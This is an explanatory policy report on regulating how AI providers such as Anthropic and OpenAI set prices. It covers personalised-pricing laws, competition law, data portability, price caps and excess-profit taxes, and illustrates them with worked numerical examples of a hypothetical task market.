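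The FTC could order Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over their negotiated contracts, their serving costs and the inputs to any pricing software. These orders wouldn't change any prices, but they could settle questions that outsiders can't. They would also cover business customers, whom most laws on personalised prices leave out. The agency would have to be careful about what it published, because detailed prices could help rivals coordinate.

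The FTC can also act against individual sellers under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), issued for comment in August, applies these tests to individual prices. Congress hasn't given the agency the power to ban such prices outright. But under the proposal, where consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, sellers should disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for it, and the types of data used.

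Someone who buys a $20 AI subscription from a public price list probably expects other people to pay $20 too, whereas a company that negotiates its own contract doesn't expect others to pay the same price. This test depends on customers' expectations, which can change. If AI providers began to quote individual prices openly and customers got used to it, the agency would find it harder to argue that anyone had been misled.

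Section 5 may give small businesses some protection. The proposal is about consumers, but one of the unfairness cases the FTC cites was against Corpay, which sells fuel cards to businesses.

States and cities have gone further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026. The table draws on *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, for the state laws and on Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) for what happened in New York in November.

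| Place | What the law covers | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, current law | Goods and services sold to consumers | Disclosure | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Most businesses | Ban | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in mid-November |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the council in November 2026 |
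| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery | No higher prices based on personal data | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Shops and delivery services | Ban | Starts July 2027 |
| Connecticut | Other businesses selling online | Disclosure | Starts July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and household goods | Ban | Starts August 2027 |

Seattle also adopted a ban in October. The February 2027 starting date that some summaries give for Connecticut comes from an earlier Act, which the state has since revised.

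New York State's disclosure law could already apply to AI subscriptions. If a provider's algorithm used a subscriber's personal data to set the price, the provider would have to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Maryland's and New Jersey's bans on such pricing can't apply, because they cover only food and household products. Connecticut's ban applies to retailers and includes digital goods, so its effect on AI may depend on whether a chatbot subscription counts as a good or a service.

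Disclosure helps users who can switch assistants. A subscriber who sees the New York warning on one assistant can try another, but a user whose task only one model can do still has to pay.

Exceptions for discounts can weaken a ban. In the market of 111 tasks, a provider could set a list price of $500 for every task, then discount contract reviews to $60 and memos to $3. It would charge the same prices as under perfect discrimination, and nobody would pay more than the list price. Connecticut and New Jersey make this harder by requiring sellers to publish the terms of many discounts. New York's unsigned bill also covers the reference price from which a seller calculates a discount.

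These laws also depend on two people buying the same thing. A provider that charged everyone $3 for a memo and $500 for a fault diagnosis could argue that these are different services and that it set prices by task, not by customer. A court might well accept this, at least if the provider based the price only on the request and not on the customer's history.

The largest gap is business use, because data such as a factory's sensor logs aren't a consumer's personal data. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Business customers would usually do better to rely on a contract term that bars the provider from using their requests to set prices.

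Even a covered customer may struggle to prove a loss. New Jersey lets consumers sue for three times their damages, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate those damages. One approach is to compare what the customer paid with the seller's most profitable single price. If the provider had charged each task's full value, the user with the broken machine would have lost $440 by this measure, while the contract users would have lost nothing because they would have paid $60 either way.

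Federal law may override state laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, according to DLA Piper (2026). It isn't clear whether a law on pricing algorithms would count as an AI law, and the answer would depend on the wording.

### European rules on personal data

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if the sellers personalised the price through automated decision-making. Sellers don't have to say how much the price changed or why. Like the New York law, this leaves the buyer to find out whether the personal price is a good one.

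The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes data about identifiable people. A provider needs a legal basis for using such data to set prices, and it generally can't reuse data it collected for an incompatible purpose. People also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. European data-protection authorities have said such decisions could include setting a price so high that it shuts someone out, but an extra $10 a month is unlikely to qualify.

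The GDPR gives businesses some indirect protection. When a company sends data about its staff or customers to a model under a business contract, the provider usually acts on the company's behalf and may use the data only as instructed, so it couldn't freely search those prompts for signs of what the company would pay. The factory's sensor logs would not be protected unless they identified somebody.

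The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. The Commission's 2025 consultation on the act asked about personalised pricing, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on the text, which usually takes years. As a consumer law, the act would do little for business customers.

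Restricting only some data can backfire, because pricing software may rely more on the information it still has. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid users' employment details, some models relied more on the remaining information in their insurance recommendations.

### Competition law

Regulators can use merger control before any provider has raised prices. US law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The 2023 guidelines presume this when a merger raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. Du put the AI market's index at 2,086, so a merger between providers with shares of 10% and 8% would add 160 points and trigger the presumption. Blocking it would preserve a rival, unless the smaller provider then ran out of money or chips.

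Some AI partnerships fall short of a merger. In March 2025, the CMA decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law, because Microsoft hadn't gained enough control. Merger law also doesn't apply when a provider gets ahead by building a better model.

US monopolisation law has a similar limit. A violation requires both monopoly power and conduct that gains or keeps that power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that charging a monopoly price isn't illegal in itself. So if only one US provider could diagnose the factory's fault, it could lawfully charge $500. But it might break the law if it used its power to stop cloud companies from hosting its rivals.

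Monopoly cases can restore competition, but they are slow and may discourage aggressive behaviour that is good for customers, such as deep discounts. Five years after a US court first ordered Apple to allow links to other ways to pay, the courts still haven't settled what commission it can charge on purchases made through those links.

Collusion requires an agreement, so matching token prices alone don't prove it. California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig, it forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm that relies on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing another company into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Anthropic and OpenAI could still read each other's public price lists, which also helps them undercut each other.

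The EU and the UK can act against a high price itself, but only if the seller is dominant. Under the usual test, from the 1978 *United Brands* judgment, a price is abusive if it is excessive compared with the cost and also unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal applied the test in the App Store case.

For an AI model, the result depends heavily on how the authority spreads the cost of training. Suppose training costs $500 a month in the market of 111 tasks. At a price of $60, the provider sells only eleven tasks, so each costs about $46 including training, and the price doesn't look very excessive. If it sold all 111, each would cost about $5.50. The provider has raised its own average cost by pricing out the memos, which makes its price look fairer. An authority should therefore also estimate what the average cost would be at a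 lower price.

Proving dominance is another obstacle. EU authorities rarely find a company dominant with a market share below 40%, and Du put OpenAI's share at 34%. They would have to show that a narrower market exists, such as one for models that can do a particular kind of valuable work. If they succeeded, customers might get lower prices, but the provider would have less reason to develop something no rival can do.

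### Rules for large platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm each time. A company normally qualifies if it passes a financial threshold and one of its services on the Act's list has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The list includes search engines, virtual assistants, operating systems and cloud computing. Generative AI has no category of its own, so a chatbot would have to fit one of the existing categories to be covered.

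The EU's Digital Markets Act could help AI users by stopping the owner of a phone operating system from favouring its own assistant. It doesn't generally limit what gatekeepers, the large platforms it regulates, can charge. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the Act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Covering them could make it easier for customers to combine one company's cloud with another's models. The rules can also delay products. In 2024 Apple held back some AI features in the EU and blamed the Act.

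The UK's version is called strategic market status. The CMA must find that a company has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. It can then write rules for that company, including on fair terms. When it designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included AI-generated search summaries but left out the Gemini assistant.

The CMA's pending decision on Microsoft's business software may matter more for AI prices. If the CMA required Microsoft to give other companies' assistants the same access to office documents that its own assistant has, customers would have closer alternatives, and Microsoft couldn't charge extra just because its assistant was built in. The CMA would have to monitor that access closely, since slower access could have much the same effect as a higher fee.

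In the US, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 limits a supplier's ability to charge competing business customers different prices when this may harm competition, but it almost certainly doesn't cover AI subscriptions or tokens. It applies to "commodities", which courts interpret as goods and not services. If Congress extended it to services, sellers could still defend a discount by showing that the customer cost less to serve or that they were matching a rival's offer. They might also withdraw large customers' discounts without lowering small customers' prices.

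### Making it easier to leave

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects business customers as well as consumers. Cloud providers must help customers move their data and can't require more than two months' notice to leave. Until 12 January 2027 they can charge only what a switch costs them, and after that they can't charge for it. The Act probably covers many hosted AI services, although its definition of the services it covers was written for cloud computing.

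For AI, ending switching charges will probably make little difference, because moving text costs almost nothing compared with adapting agents to a different model. The notice rules may help more, but providers can still charge a penalty when customers leave a fixed-term contract early. Providers may also recover lost fees by charging all customers slightly more.

Portability rules address the context that a model builds up about its user. Under the GDPR, individuals can obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided. That should include their conversations with an assistant, but probably not the conclusions it has drawn from them. The Data Act gives business customers a right to the data their use generates, with an exemption for the provider's trade secrets.

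A more useful rule for AI would require providers to export saved memories, instructions and corrections in a format that other models can use. In the earlier example, moving would cost the law firm $600, so its provider could add up to $25 a month to the bill over two years. If an export tool reduced that cost to $120, the provider could add only $5 a month. The tool would need good security, because anyone who broke into the account could take everything at once.

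Regulators can also limit contracts that discourage customers from using a second provider. US law restricts exclusive deals that shut rivals out of a substantial part of a market, and EU and UK law restrict exclusivity by dominant companies. Discounts can have a similar effect. In the earlier cloud example, a rival had to charge less than $1 million for $2 million of work, because the customer would lose its whole 10% discount if it moved that work.

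If a regulator let the provider withdraw the discount only on the work that moved to the rival, the company would pay $7.2 million for the remaining $8 million of work, and the rival could charge up to $1.8 million. Providers might respond with smaller discounts, since they could no longer use them to win all of a customer's work.

Existing law does little to stop AI providers from banning resale. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *UsedSoft* (2012) that buyers of permanent licences for downloaded software could resell them, but this doesn't extend to online services. If resale of AI access were allowed, customers charged low prices could sell to those charged high ones, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the provider had inferred what customers would pay. But the provider would probably withdraw its cheapest offers, such as subscriptions that include far more use than the same money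 buys at per-token prices.

### Controlling prices

The US, the EU and the UK have no general price control on AI models. Governments usually regulate prices in industries such as water and electricity networks, where customers have no alternative and the product changes slowly. AI models change every few months, so a regulator would constantly have to decide whether a new model was a better product or the same product at a higher price.

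The table shows how some rules would work in the market of 111 tasks if the provider had no private rivals. In this example, one law firm needs all ten contract reviews, one factory needs the diagnosis, and each memo belongs to a different person.

| Rule | What the provider charges | Provider earns | Users keep | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the provider can recognise simple-looking tasks | $3 for those, $60 for the rest | $735 | $554 | $0 |
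| One price for every task | $60 | $649 | $440 | $200 |
| One price, capped at $3 | $3 | $222 | $1,067 | $0 |
| Price per task capped at $3, access fee uncapped | $3 per task plus $497 a month | $1,016 | $73 | $200 |
| Public model does memos and reviews for $1 | $500 for the diagnosis | $499 | $790 | $0 |

A non-discrimination duty that forces one price makes both sides worse off here. Nobody buys a memo, and the two short reviews that used to cost $3 now cost $60. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* similarly argues that a personal coupon for something a customer hasn't bought in months can lead to a purchase that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

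The same duty would help users if the provider could recognise only the diagnosis, because users would keep $440 instead of nothing. The regulator therefore needs to know what the provider can recognise before it requires a single price. It also needs to know how closely rivals compete, because in the earlier example of two competing providers, a ban on individual prices would have doubled the providers' profits at customers' expense.

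A cap at $3 looks much better for users, since every task gets done and they keep $1,067. But if the cap applies only to the price per task, the provider can add a monthly access fee. If that fee is $497, the factory and the law firm still subscribe, the memo writers leave, and the provider earns more than 4.5 times what the regulator intended. Athey and Scott Morton find the same kind of shift between fees in their model of a whole economy.

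A provider could still get around a cap on both fees. If a regulator halved the price of a token, the provider could let its model use twice as many tokens on each task. A cap on the total bill for a completed task would prevent that, but the provider could then save money by giving shorter, worse answers.

Price caps work particularly badly when chips are scarce. Suppose the providers can handle only ten tasks a month. At a market price of $60, the capacity goes to the fault diagnosis and nine reviews, which are worth $1,040 in total. With a $2 cap, all 111 users want a place, and if providers choose among them at random, the ten tasks served are worth a total of only about $126 on average.

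A cap also has to leave enough to pay for training. If training costs $500 a month, the provider makes a monthly profit of $149 when the price is $60 and loses $278 when it is $3. At $3, it might keep selling the existing model as long as the price covered the serving cost, but it would have no reason to train another. Athey and Scott Morton warn that restricting profits too much could weaken innovation if those profits are the main reward for investing in frontier AI.

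### Public models and profit taxes

A public or subsidised model gives users an alternative without price controls on private companies. One example is Switzerland's Apertus, an open-weight model that public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025.

In the example, a public model that can do memos and reviews raises what users keep to $790. But it raises the factory's bill from $60 to $500, because the provider no longer has to set a price that reviewers will pay. Taxpayers would also have to fund the training and keep funding new versions as private models improved. Public money may do more good on the tasks where private competition is weakest than on another general chatbot.

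A tax on excess profits changes who gets the money after the provider has captured it. In the example, a 50% tax on the provider's earnings leaves it $324.50 at a price of $60, $249.50 at $500 and $111 at $3. The provider still earns the most at $60, so users pay the same and the memos still go unwritten. Users gain only if the government spends the revenue on them or cuts their other taxes.

It is hard to decide which of a young company's profits are excessive. In 2022 the EU imposed a levy of at least 33% on fossil-fuel companies' profits that were more than 20% above their recent average. Under a similar rule, almost any profit would count as excess for an AI provider that had lost money in all the earlier years. For now, a tax on excess profits might raise very little. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite the high margin reported for serving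 its customers.

A country that imports its AI may be able to tax little of the provider's profit, although it could tax local sales. Sellers tend to pass on part of a sales tax, so users might end up paying some of it.

### Matching the tool to the facts

The table assumes that an investigator has already compared customers with similar serving costs.

| What the investigator finds | First tool to consider |
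|---|---|
| Customers appear to pay different amounts, but the contracts are secret | An order to produce contracts, costs and pricing inputs |
| Consumers pay more because of their personal data | Disclosure and data-protection law, or a ban where one applies |
| A business pays more because of what its prompts contain | A contract term against using prompts for pricing, then competition law if the provider is dominant |
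| Prices rise at renewal and few customers leave | Portability, shorter notice periods and limits on loyalty discounts |
| A leading provider wants to buy a close rival | Merger control |
| A provider blocks rivals from clouds, devices or office software | Monopolisation law, the Digital Markets Act or strategic market status |
| Prices stay level while costs fall and chips stand idle | A collusion investigation |
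| Prices are high and every provider's chips are busy | Measures to expand capacity, not a price cap |
| One provider has stayed far ahead for years without excluding anyone | Unfair-price law in the EU or UK, or a public alternative |

If two rows apply, it usually makes sense to start with the one that gives customers more alternatives. Better alternatives limit every kind of price increase, including those a regulator hasn't thought of, whereas a ban on one pricing method may only lead the provider to use another.

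### Whether to act now or wait

The strongest reason to wait is that competition seems to be working in much of the market. The top models' token prices fell in November, open-weight models have taken a lot of the routine work, and Nordhaus's estimates suggest that innovators' share of the gains usually shrinks over time. Without a good estimate of how much of business users' gains providers capture, a regulator capping prices today couldn't tell whether they were too high, or by how much.

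Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford lawyers to track a dozen definitions of personalised pricing, while a small company that hosts open-weight models may not. An early rule written for per-token pricing could also be out of date within a year if providers moved to charging for completed work.

Waiting is risky, though, because these tools take years to work. Ofcom published its study of the cloud market in October 2023, but the CMA's decision on Microsoft's business software isn't due until February 2027, and the CMA would still have to write the rules after that. In that time, a provider that doubled its price at each annual renewal, as in the earlier example, could get close to charging the full value of the work.

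Athey and Scott Morton add a reason that applies to whole countries. If AI replaces local firms and skilled staff, rebuilding that capacity may be expensive, so the country's alternatives to a foreign provider get worse over time and its bargaining position weakens. A hostile government with aims other than profit could also gain control of the provider. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that a country might get better terms by using what it controls, such as access to valuable data or its financial system.

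Concentrated profits could also make later action harder. Athey and Scott Morton point out that owners of very profitable AI companies, even domestic ones, may gain enough political influence to resist taxation.

These arguments support adopting some tools early but not others. Portability rules, merger reviews and orders for information are useful even if providers turn out to have little pricing power, and they do fairly little harm if they prove unnecessary. Portability is also much easier to require before companies have built thousands of agents around one provider's system. Price caps and excess-profit taxes can do more damage if the regulator has misjudged the market, so the case for waiting is much stronger for them.
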